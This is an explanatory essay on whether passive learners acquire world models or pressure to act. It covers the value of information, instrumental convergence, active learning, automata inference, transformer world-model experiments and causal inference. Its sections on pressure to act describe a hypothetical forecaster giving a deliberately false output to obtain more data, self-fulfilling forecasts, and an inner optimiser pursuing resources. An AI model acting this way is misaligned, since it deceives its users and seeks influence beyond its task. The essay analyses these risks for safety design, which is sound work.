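# Can a system learn a world model without acting to improve its learning?

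## What passive learning is and where pressure to act could come from

Machine learning is a way of building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. A program that forecasts rain, for example, starts with arbitrary internal settings and outputs a probability of rain for each day in an archive of past weather. An algorithm then adjusts the settings so that the probabilities come closer to what happened. This training reduces a number called the loss, which for a forecasting program measures error.

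A program that becomes good at this may develop a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what will happen, including what would follow from an action. Researchers use the term in different ways. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), people who train programs by rewarding the results of their actions use it fairly precisely, for a learned account of how one state leads to the next together with a predictor of reward, while others apply it to video generators that don't represent actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots, finds common ground in a representation that captures how an environment changes and how actions affect it. The definition above is based on that common ground.

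Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, splits a world model into two parts. An observation rule gives the chance of each observation in each hidden state, and a transition rule gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and an action. In the rain example, the hidden state might be the position of a weather front and the observation a barometer reading. With both rules, the program can predict whether a walker would get wet without an umbrella, even though the program never walks or carries an umbrella itself.

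A predictor outputs only predictions or probabilities, which can include forecasts of an action's results. An agent selects its outputs for the effects they will have. For example, a program that outputs a 0.8 probability of rain is a predictor, and a person who reads that figure and picks up an umbrella is an agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design on this distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a predictor can forecast even the effects of publishing its own answers without choosing the answers for those effects.

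A passive learner has no part in choosing or causing its data, while an active learner chooses which question, example or experiment comes next. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that people do both every day: we get some evidence without seeking it, such as while chopping vegetables, and we seek out other evidence, such as by looking out of the window to check the weather.

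### Three senses of "passive"

"Passive" can mean that the data are fixed in advance. The rain program trains on thirty years of station records, and its outputs during training don't add to them. Bengio and colleagues use this property to argue that trying to manipulate future data collection brings no benefit within a training run. The argument covers only a single run, because they allow the observed effects of a released predictor to be added to the dataset for a later run. A series of runs can therefore respond to its own outputs.

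"Passive" can also mean that a system's outputs cannot affect its data, even if new data keep arriving. For example, a program may update every evening on the day's weather, but its forecasts don't change the weather. When publishing an answer could change the outcome, designers can try to prevent that influence. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a question-answering system that is scored only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic process compares the answer with events. Standard results on honest forecasting depend on forecasts not affecting outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that scoring methods that make honesty the best policy under this condition can stop doing so when the forecast changes the outcome.

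In the weakest sense of passive learning, the system's outputs can affect its data, but training ignores the effect. Suppose the program also forecasts whether Saturday's outdoor market will be crowded. If it publishes a forecast of a thin crowd, stallholders stay home and fewer people come. The next update takes the attendance figure as given and moves the forecast towards it, without estimating what attendance would have been under a different forecast. The claim that the program is passive therefore depends entirely on how the developers set up the training.

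### What more data is worth

A predictor does better with more data, whether or not it is passive, and the size of the improvement is easy to work out. A forecast can be scored by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. This is the Brier score, which *Brier score*, a page in the documentation for the forecasting software `scores`, describes as the most common measure for "chance of rainfall" forecasts.

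Without any evidence about the weather, the program outputs 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains. Suppose it then gets a barometer that is right 80% of the time, in both wet and dry weather. When the barometer points to rain, the program outputs 0.8. It rains four times in five, giving a squared error of 0.04, and stays dry one time in five, giving a squared error of 0.64. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and it is the same when the barometer points to dry weather. Exaggerating by outputting 1 instead of 0.8 would raise the expected squared error to 0.2. Statisticians call this score strictly proper because reporting the actual probability gives a lower expected error than any other output.

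A second barometer, equally good and with independent errors, lowers the average to about 0.118. The first barometer lowered it by 0.09 and the second by about 0.042, so each further reading helps, but less than the one before. More computation can also help, since a program rarely draws every conclusion its evidence supports.

These are averages, and true evidence can make a particular forecast worse. In Pettigrew's example, someone puts 10% on sun, 40% on wind and 50% on rain, on a day that is actually sunny. They learn, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy, and move to 20% on sun and 80% on wind. Their average squared error rises from 0.407 to 0.427, because most of the confidence taken from rain has gone to wind.

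The general result about the value of evidence in decisions is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. Suppose that carrying an umbrella causes 3 units of inconvenience, getting soaked causes 10, and the probability of rain is 0.5. Leaving the umbrella at home causes 5 units on average, so a sensible person takes it. If the same person can first check the 80% barometer without any inconvenience, they take the umbrella when the needle points to rain, which causes 3 units, and leave it when the needle points to dry, which causes 2 on average. The expected inconvenience falls from 3 units to 2.5.

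Good proved that this can never go the wrong way. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the observation comes out as k. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each k separately; someone who does not look must pick one act for all of them. The theorem then comes down to an inequality:

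Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the observation. If the umbrella cost only 1 unit, its owner would carry it whatever the barometer read, and the barometer would be worth nothing. Torsell traces Good's idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie (1997) with a theorem about accuracy. Under any strictly proper score, a forecaster expects free evidence to leave accuracy no worse, and expects it to improve accuracy whenever the evidence might shift the probabilities. This holds even when no decision depends on the evidence. The umbrella's owner may have no practical reason to consult a barometer that would still improve the forecast, so accuracy gives a broader reason to want evidence than most practical aims do.

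Both theorems have conditions. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists those behind Good's: the observation uses up no money, time or opportunity, the observer updates by the rules of probability, and looking does not itself affect the events at stake. The paper also describes an unmarked clock face with sixty positions, where a glance narrows the hand's possible positions to the true one and the two beside it. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three remaining positions are even, and vice versa, so anyone betting on odd or even knows beforehand that the glance will make the wrong answer look more likely. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of inexact perception. For a predictor, the condition that looking does not affect events matters more, because a published forecast can easily affect them.

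### From a benefit to a pressure

None of this makes a program gather data. Good's theorem is about someone who can already choose to look and who already chooses acts by their expected results. The rain program outputs a number between 0 and 1. Instrumental pressure is anything that favours gaining data, compute or influence as a means to another objective. Before the program's accuracy could create such pressure, some output must be able to obtain the data, and something must select for that output. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes a related distinction for question-answering systems, between having an incentive to influence the world and being able to do so. In the ordinary design, the system has both. For example, a respected forecast that a company will go bankrupt can scare off investors and so come true. If the system is scored only on answers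 that nobody reads, it cannot influence the world when it has an incentive to.

The barometer example shows that pressure to obtain data can depend on how the program is selected. Suppose the weather service installs a second barometer in any town where the program outputs exactly 0.5, so that an output can now obtain data. On a day when the evidence supports 0.8, a false 0.5 raises the expected error by 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25, and the new barometer then lowers it by about 0.042 on every later day. If training scores each forecast only against that day's weather, it pushes the program away from the false 0.5. If the developers instead try many versions and keep the one with the lowest total error over a month, a version that outputs 0.5 once will, on average, have a lower total than one that never does by the third day with two barometers. The data reduce later error by the same amount in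 both cases. The winning version has to be among those tried, but it doesn't need any representation of barometers or of its own future.

Selection of this kind could enter at four places, the most visible of which is the objective. A loss that counts only current error doesn't reward a system for getting better data later, whereas a loss totalled over a long future does. Some designers also reward an agent directly for information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty. Levine contrasts an agent that maximises utility, and values information only because it improves later choices, with an "active predictor", whose objective has a separate term for what it expects to learn.

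Training can select for influence even when the loss has no term for it. Developers save many versions of a model and release one. Bengio and colleagues warn against choosing among saved versions by their error after release, because that favours versions that make their own forecasts come true. For example, a market forecaster would look accurate on such a test if its pessimistic forecasts came true by keeping people away. Their proposed safeguard, consequence-invariant training, rules out any step that favours a candidate because of the effects its predictions would have once deployed.

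Pressure to act could also come from the learned model's own computations. Training keeps whatever calculations produce a low loss, and these might include an inner optimiser, a search process with its own objective. Such a process could favour data-gathering outputs that the outer loss never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors over many questions, and that models with such a pattern are very rare at every level of loss. Their argument addresses harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, but it is weaker against a small, isolated deviation, such as a single false prediction of 0.5.

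People, or ordinary code around the model (a "scaffold"), can also do the selecting. A short loop could use the rain program to estimate how much a new barometer in each town would reduce the program's error, then order one for the town with the largest reduction. The program is still a predictor, but the program and loop together select outputs for their effects, so they make up an agent. Of the four places, this is the easiest to create by accident. When code does the selecting, it is probably also the easiest to inspect, because someone wrote the criterion down.

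### Is accuracy a goal that makes resources useful?

The best-known reason to expect such pressure is instrumental convergence, a general argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined and named in 2012. An agent with a goal compares actions by how well they serve it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent still exists and has more money, energy and computing power, because it can then do everything it could have done without them and more. So agents with very different final goals should tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless something counteracts this. Good's theorem is a rigorous special case in which the resource is information. It shows that, for any utility function, having the option to gather information before acting never lowers expected utility.

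Researchers disagree about how much follows from the general version. Häggström, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, calls the framework tentative but the only one available for predicting the goals of advanced AI. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to recent attempts to prove that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power. A resource can be useful for a goal and still not be worth getting, as was true of information in the cheap umbrella example.

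Bengio and colleagues consider the objection to their own design that accuracy is a goal like any other, and that a capable enough predictor pursuing it would seek data, computing power and its own survival. They answer that training can exclude every signal that rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, and that forecasting those effects does not require optimising for them.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "accuracy" means. Accuracy on a fixed archive gives a system little reason to act, because a new barometer can't change its score on last year's weather. More computing power would improve that score, but the system can't obtain any through the forecasts it makes during training. Accuracy over all future forecasts gives it a strong reason to act, because more instruments would raise that accuracy, and so would a more predictable world. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster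 has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p, so pushing the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.09.

Training on an archive selects for the first kind of accuracy, but the finished program might still pursue the second. Two programs might have the same low loss, one because its settings encode how weather fronts move, and the other because it works out which outputs will keep its error low and produces those. Their forecasts on the archive could be identical. They would differ only in a town where an output of 0.5 brings a second barometer.

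## Inferring a hidden machine from its outputs

The advantage of choosing one's own data is easiest to calculate when the world contains a single unknown number. Suppose that a type of rope breaks under any load above some limit between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and a learner wants to know the limit to within a kilogram. A passive learner gets records of random loads and whether the rope held. Only the heaviest load that held and the lightest that broke the rope matter. With about 1,000 records, each is about a kilogram from the limit on average. An active learner can try 500 kilograms, go to 250 if the rope breaks or 750 if it holds, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten tests narrow it to less than a kilogram.

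To find the limit with an error of at most ε, as a fraction of the whole range, the passive learner needs a number of labelled examples at least proportional to 1/ε, while the halving method needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the standard example of an exponential speedup. Finding the limit to within a gram would take the passive learner about a million records and the halving method about twenty tests.

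Choosing helps much less when most answers carry little information. Suppose an engine shakes dangerously only in a narrow band of speeds, a thousandth of its range. A smooth run at one speed doesn't show whether the band lies above or below it, so the learner can't start halving the range until a test happens to hit the band, which can take hundreds of tries. *Activized Learning* (2011) treats this kind of problem, and its method predicts "never" if every label in its initial search is negative. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, cites a result by Dasgupta that in two or more dimensions the worst case takes about 1/ε labels even when the learner picks them. Halving also works badly with even slight noise, according to the survey. For example, if one weak rope breaks early, the learner discards the half of the range that contains the limit.

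### Learning a machine by asking

Most worlds have a state that changes, unlike the rope's limit, which is fixed. A finite automaton is a simple model of such a world. It has a finite number of states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the input. An observer sees the inputs and an output, such as whether a lamp is on, but never the state.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave an algorithm, L*, that identifies any such machine exactly. It uses two kinds of query, which the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence of inputs and gets the output at the end. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either accepts it or supplies a counterexample, an input sequence for which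 the automaton gives the wrong output.

For example, a lamp with one button starts on, goes off at the first press, and comes on again at every third press. The machine has three states because it has to count to three, but the learner sees only "on" or "off". L* records its results in a table. Each row stands for a number of presses so far, and each column for a test of what happens next. L* treats rows with the same entries as the same state until a new column shows a difference between them.

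At first the only column records the lamp's present output. The lamp is on after no presses and off after one, so there seem to be two states. It is also off after two presses, which matches the row for one press. The learner now has a next state for each state, and it proposes a machine that goes off at the first press and stays off. The teacher rejects this machine and gives three presses as the counterexample, since the lamp is then on.

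L* adds rows for the counterexample and everything leading up to it. The rows for one and two presses both read "off", yet one more press leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. They can't be the same state, so L* adds a column for the output after one more press:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
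| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |
| 4 | off | off |

There are three different rows, and the rows for three and four presses repeat those for none and one. The learner proposes a cycle of three states, and the teacher accepts it after six membership queries and two equivalence queries. For larger machines, the running time grows polynomially with the number of states, according to *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016). In a later version of the algorithm, it grows only logarithmically with the length of the longest counterexample.

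In practice, there is rarely a teacher who can inspect a whole proposed machine and find its mistake, so researchers test it instead. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026), for example, the program feeds random input sequences to the real machine and looks for one that makes the proposed machine give a different output.

### Learning the same machine from given data

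A learner that can't ask questions and has only a fixed list of input sequences with their outputs can still infer the machine if the list has the right examples. A list covering zero to five presses of the lamp contains everything in the table above, and a passive algorithm can rebuild the three-state machine from it. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes the idea of a characteristic sample, a set of examples from which a given algorithm gets the right answer, even if more correct examples are added. Someone who knows the machine can therefore choose data that make passive learning easy.

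The problem is harder when nobody has chosen the examples for their usefulness. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given list of examples is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A learner might not need the smallest automaton, but Pitt and Warmuth showed that even if it may use n² or n¹⁰ states to imitate a machine with n states, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on every such machine and every source of examples.

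These results don't rule out a learner that predicts well without outputting an automaton. Kearns and Valiant addressed that case in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, using an argument from codebreaking. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce any number of pairs of encrypted and original messages to use as training examples for decryption. A short decryption program exists, since the owner of the key uses one, but the code is secure only if nobody can learn that program from examples. Kearns and Valiant encoded the examples so that a fairly small automaton could decrypt them. A polynomial-time learner that predicted even slightly better than guessing for every automaton, whatever form its predictions took, would therefore break the code.

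All three theorems rest on unproved assumptions. Gold's depends on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Pitt and Warmuth's depends on RP ≠ NP, which extends the conjecture to methods that make random choices. Neither conjecture has been disproved.

Kearns and Valiant's theorem assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: breaking the RSA cryptosystem, factoring certain products of two primes called Blum integers, or recognising which numbers are squares in modular arithmetic. A large quantum computer could solve all three, so the theorem applies only to ordinary computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither scheme relies on these three problems, so the attacks don't weaken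 the assumption, and Anthropic reports that neither attack currently affects any production system. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, since all three problems would be easy if P equalled NP. Kearns and Valiant also give a general method for deriving hardness results from other functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse without a secret, which could be used if RSA were broken.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases may be unusual. Codes are hard to learn because people designed them to be, unlike a taxi map or a weather system. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) gives a passive algorithm for machines whose transition rules are random. For almost all such machines, the algorithm learns to predict labels in polynomial time from random input sequences, each with a single yes-or-no label at the end.

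### Worlds where experiments are slow

A combination lock is hard to learn even by experiment. With a four-digit code, it needs only six states: one for each number of correct digits from zero to four, and one in which it stays jammed until someone resets it. Each wrong code rules out only itself. Trying the 10,000 codes in order takes about 5,000 tries on average, while watching somebody enter random codes takes about 10,000. Choosing which codes to try therefore only halves the average, and each extra digit makes both methods take ten times as long. L* avoids this search only because its teacher has to answer with the code when the learner proposes a lock that never opens.

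Experiments can also fail to help with more complex kinds of rule. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* shows that learning Boolean formulas is as hard as factoring Blum integers, even when the learner can choose inputs and see their outputs (membership queries) and only has to predict slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs.

L* also assumes that the learner can return the machine to its starting state before every query. A robot exploring a building can't do this. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, replaced the reset with a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. If someone has already pressed the lamp's button an unknown number of times, the learner can press it twice and note the output after each press. "Off, on" means the total is now a multiple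 of three, "on, off" means one more than a multiple, and "off, off" means two more. The learner then knows the machine's state, which serves the same purpose as a reset.

The algorithm can't determine in advance that two presses are enough, because that depends on the machine it is learning. It can start with a shorter sequence, such as one press, and treat identical outputs as the same state. But "off" after one press can mean either of two states, so the same later presses will produce different outputs from what the algorithm treats as one state. This contradiction shows that the sequence is too short, so the algorithm extends it. The method still needs counterexamples from a teacher, and it can't undo permanent effects. For example, if a combination lock has no reset, the algorithm can learn nothing more after the first wrong digit.

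### Taxi routes

Neural networks trained on large amounts of given data often predict well despite the hardness theorems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether such networks also recover the machine behind the data. The machine was the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million near-shortest routes, and a third from 91 million random walks.

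Nearly 100% of the turns that each network ranked highest were legal. This result is weaker than it sounds. The paper shows why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The paper's own tests use the same principle as the columns in L*'s table: two histories lead to the same state exactly when every continuation has the same result after both. A compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The true map scores 1, the network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A distinction test checks whether a network separates routes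 that lead to different states, and the random-walk network was almost perfect on it. But the map Vafa and colleagues drew from that network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

Without detours, the shortest-route network produced valid routes 99% of the time. When detours replaced 1% of its turns, that rate fell below 70%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

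Later work has changed the interpretation of these results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and it scored 0.65 on compression. When they also trained it to predict its own next internal state, its compression score rose to 0.71, and its share of valid routes under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%.

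In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network from the 2024 experiment. They could read the taxi's position from it with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new position. So the network had a good map and used it. It made mistakes because its representations of different intersections overlap. On long routes with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position became weak enough for another intersection's representation to interfere. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions in the training data and 5.4% in the test. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

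The 2024 tests therefore found a real weakness, but for this network the cause was mostly a failure to track its position on the map. The networks trained on more direct routes did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 17.1% of intersections from one that was the same size as the random-walk network. It had also seen less data, but the kind of route probably matters too, because routes that are always close to the shortest provide little information about the streets they avoid.

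### Orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and examined its predictions of the forces it hadn't been shown. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict these accurately.

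Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same software found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

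In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to the format of the data. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network was given. With two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the network encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly.

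The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, so selecting for low error alone would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Either description works for an undisturbed planet, but if something pushed the planet, an ellipse fitted to its earlier path would give the wrong forecast, while the force law would still apply. A full world model has to handle such cases, and a model can predict undisturbed orbits accurately without being able to do so.

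### What the cost of passivity implies

None of these networks could fill the gaps in their data. The routes and orbits were fixed before training began, and when a taxi network predicted an unusual turn, no taxi took it to provide new data. Researchers made all the improvements, by choosing random walks over shortest routes, training for longer or changing the format.

The theorems likewise show how much harder learning can be without queries. The rope takes 1,000 records instead of ten tests, and for some automata, no fast algorithm can solve the problem without queries. The theorems don't show that a passive learner will try to make queries. L* makes them because Angluin wrote that step into it. A passive algorithm with an uninformative list returns a poor automaton and stops, without requesting better data. The difficulty of passive learning does give designers a reason to let a system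 make queries, particularly since experiments can also separate causes from correlations that look the same in passive records.

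## Telling cause from correlation without intervening

A barometer helps predict rain, but turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Passive records often aren't enough to distinguish this kind of link from one between cause and effect. Suppose a factory logs the temperature X and the vibration Y of a motor every hour, and rescales both to mean 0 and variance 1. The readings follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. Heat might cause vibration by loosening a bearing, in which case Y = 0.8X + noise. Or vibration might cause heat through friction, in which case X = 0.8Y + noise. In both equations the noise has variance 0.36 and is independent of the cause.

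The two equations produce exactly the same distribution of readings, so even an endless log can't favour one over the other. But they disagree about interventions. Suppose engineers use a heater to hold the temperature at 1, which is the intervention do(X = 1). If heat causes vibration, the mean of Y rises to 0.8. If friction causes the heat, the mean of Y stays at 0, because the heater overrides the effect of friction on temperature and leaves the vibration alone. A heavy load could also cause both, without either affecting the other:

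| Explanation | Mean of Y in hours when X happens to be 1 | Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | Mean of X under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat causes vibration | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Vibration causes heat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Load causes both | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A program trained on the log can reach a low error by learning only what happens to occur. A world model also has to cover the results of actions, which the log doesn't contain.

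### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). "Seeing" covers how likely Y is when someone observes X, and "doing" covers how likely Y would be if someone set X. "Imagining" covers what would have happened in a past case if X had been different. For example, suppose the temperature and the vibration were both 1 at noon yesterday. If heat causes vibration, the heat contributed 0.8 and the noise 0.2, so the vibration would have been 0.2 at a temperature of 0. If friction causes the heat, the vibration would still have been 1.

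Answers at different levels can favor opposite choices. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of numbers for this example, the youngest 40% of patients would recover under treatment 0 and only the youngest 30% under treatment 1. In the clinic's records, nobody recovers after treatment 0 and 37.5% recover after treatment 1. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure only 30%. If a program predicted recoveries perfectly from the clinic's records, someone who used its predictions as advice would choose the wrong treatment.

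*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that this gap is the normal case. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that the facts at one level almost never determine all the facts at the next. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every causal model there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains the same result.

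Similarly, experiments generally can't answer questions at the third level. Suppose half of patients recover when given a drug, and the same share recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. A trial comparing treated and untreated patients gives the same result either way. The exceptions are systems with no randomness between cause and effect, such as one in which Y always copies X.

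Earlier hardness results concerned learners that needed too much computation, but under this theorem neither faster computers nor a longer log of the same kind would help. The predictor needs the results of interventions or an assumption about how the data arose. This is the basis of a causal objection to the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. Bareinboim and colleagues stress, however, that their theorem doesn't rule out causal inference from passive data, since mild assumptions are often enough.

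### What passive records can settle

One such assumption is that the noise is non-Gaussian and independent of the cause. Suppose the equation is still Y = 0.8X + noise, but X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but Y now has only four possible values: 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Predicting Y as 0.8X leaves an error of 0.6 or −0.6, equally often for both values of X. Predicting X as 0.8Y leaves an error of size 0.12 when Y is 1.4 or −1.4, and 0.84 when Y is 0.2 or −0.2. This second error depends on Y, so it can't be independent noise, and the equation can only run from X to Y. In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues published a general method based on this idea for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise.

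The assumption of linearity is essential. The same data also fit a noiseless rule in which Y causes X, with X equal to 1 whenever Y is positive and −1 whenever Y is negative. The data rule out only linear explanations in which Y causes X, so the learner needs a reason to ignore nonlinear ones.

Patterns among three variables can also show the direction of causation. Suppose a heavier load and a warmer room both heat the motor, but load and room temperature vary independently. Among hours when the motor is equally hot, the two are correlated, because if the load was light, the room was probably warm. When two unrelated variables become correlated among cases where a third has the same value, the third is their common effect, provided that no unrecorded causes are involved.

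A change of environment gives further evidence. Suppose the motors in a second factory vary more in temperature, with variance 4 instead of 1. If heat causes vibration, the equation Y = 0.8X + noise still holds there, but the coefficient in the best equation for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to about 1.1. If vibration instead causes heat through friction, both the spread of vibrations and the effect of friction would have to differ between the factories. A learner that assumes only one mechanism changed can conclude that heat is the cause, even though it did nothing to bring about the change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also makes the point that a shift in the data can in principle reveal a causal direction that the original data left open.

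The most direct way to learn about causes passively is from a record of someone else's experiment. If an engineer's report gives the average vibration after heating the motor, a reader can tell whether heat affects vibration. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper remain interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The same applies to a language model trained on it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) similarly attributes language models' causal knowledge to scientific texts, which often state the effects of interventions. Developers of video models add recordings of robots' actions to their training data for a related reason.

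Records help only with systems that someone has experimented on, and ideally they should show which values the experimenter set. Without such labels, an hour in which an engineer heated the motor looks like any other hot hour. However, Lampinen and colleagues mention a 2022 method that can infer causes even from unlabelled interventions.

### How many experiments are enough

A few well-chosen experiments can often reveal the direction of cause when records don't. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many are needed in the worst case for a system with N variables. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no biased sampling. Each "experiment" includes enough trials to establish exactly which variables are related.

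Randomising a variable removes the influence of its causes but leaves its effects in place. If X still varies with Y after someone randomises X, then X affects Y. If it doesn't, either Y affects X or there is no link, and telling which takes a second test, such as observing both without disturbing either. When experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal links among N variables, where N is greater than two, and in the worst case they need that many.

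Randomising several variables at once takes far fewer experiments. For example, experimenters can number 16 variables from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. In the first experiment they randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. In a fifth round they only observe, which finds the links that the first four experiments cut. They therefore need five experiments instead of fifteen. In general, the number of experiments for N variables is the whole part of log₂(N), plus one, so 1,000 variables need only ten. If experimenters can randomise at most four of the 16 variables at once, they need seven.

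So passive data and experiments complement each other, and a learner can find causes without unlimited power to act. But these counts assume ideal conditions. Hidden causes or a variable that nobody can randomise would make the task harder, and it may take many trials to establish whether two noisy variables are related.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Even if a passive learner can't discover a new causal link from observations, it might learn how to find one. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in a simple environment with five variables, A to E, joined by randomly generated causal links. The program first explores for five steps, in each of which it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and observes the effect on the others. It then receives the name of a variable to maximise, and its reward is that variable's value after it acts.

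The training data came from a hand-written expert program that intervened on every variable once and then worked out the best action. The learner, a transformer, never acted during training. It only adjusted its parameters to make the expert's recorded actions more probable.

The researchers excluded from training every graph in which D affected E, even indirectly. This left 1,277 graph structures, including some in which D and E were correlated because of a common cause. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. The best way to raise E was sometimes to set D and sometimes to set a variable that affected E through D. The learner had to find the link through its own interventions, and it earned close to the maximum reward in both cases. Its final choices matched the best ones significantly more often than four simpler rules did. One rule repeated the intervention that had given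 the goal variable its highest value, and another chose the variable with the strongest statistical relation to the goal.

The learner did much worse when, in both training and testing, it could only observe the undisturbed system instead of intervening during an exploration phase, though it still did better than without any exploration. It also generalised less well when trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, and did poorly on new graphs when trained on 195. A learner trained on linear systems still earned over 75% of the maximum reward on non-linear ones.

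The five-variable expert always experiments on every variable, so copying its experiments takes little judgement. A second test used ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, and an input marked which five. The expert experimented only on those. When the researchers marked combinations that had never appeared in training, the learner intervened once on each marked variable, ignored the rest, and used the results to reach the goal. It had therefore learned a procedure that it could apply to new combinations of variables. But because the input marked the variables that mattered, the test doesn't show that the learner could work out for itself which experiments would be most informative.

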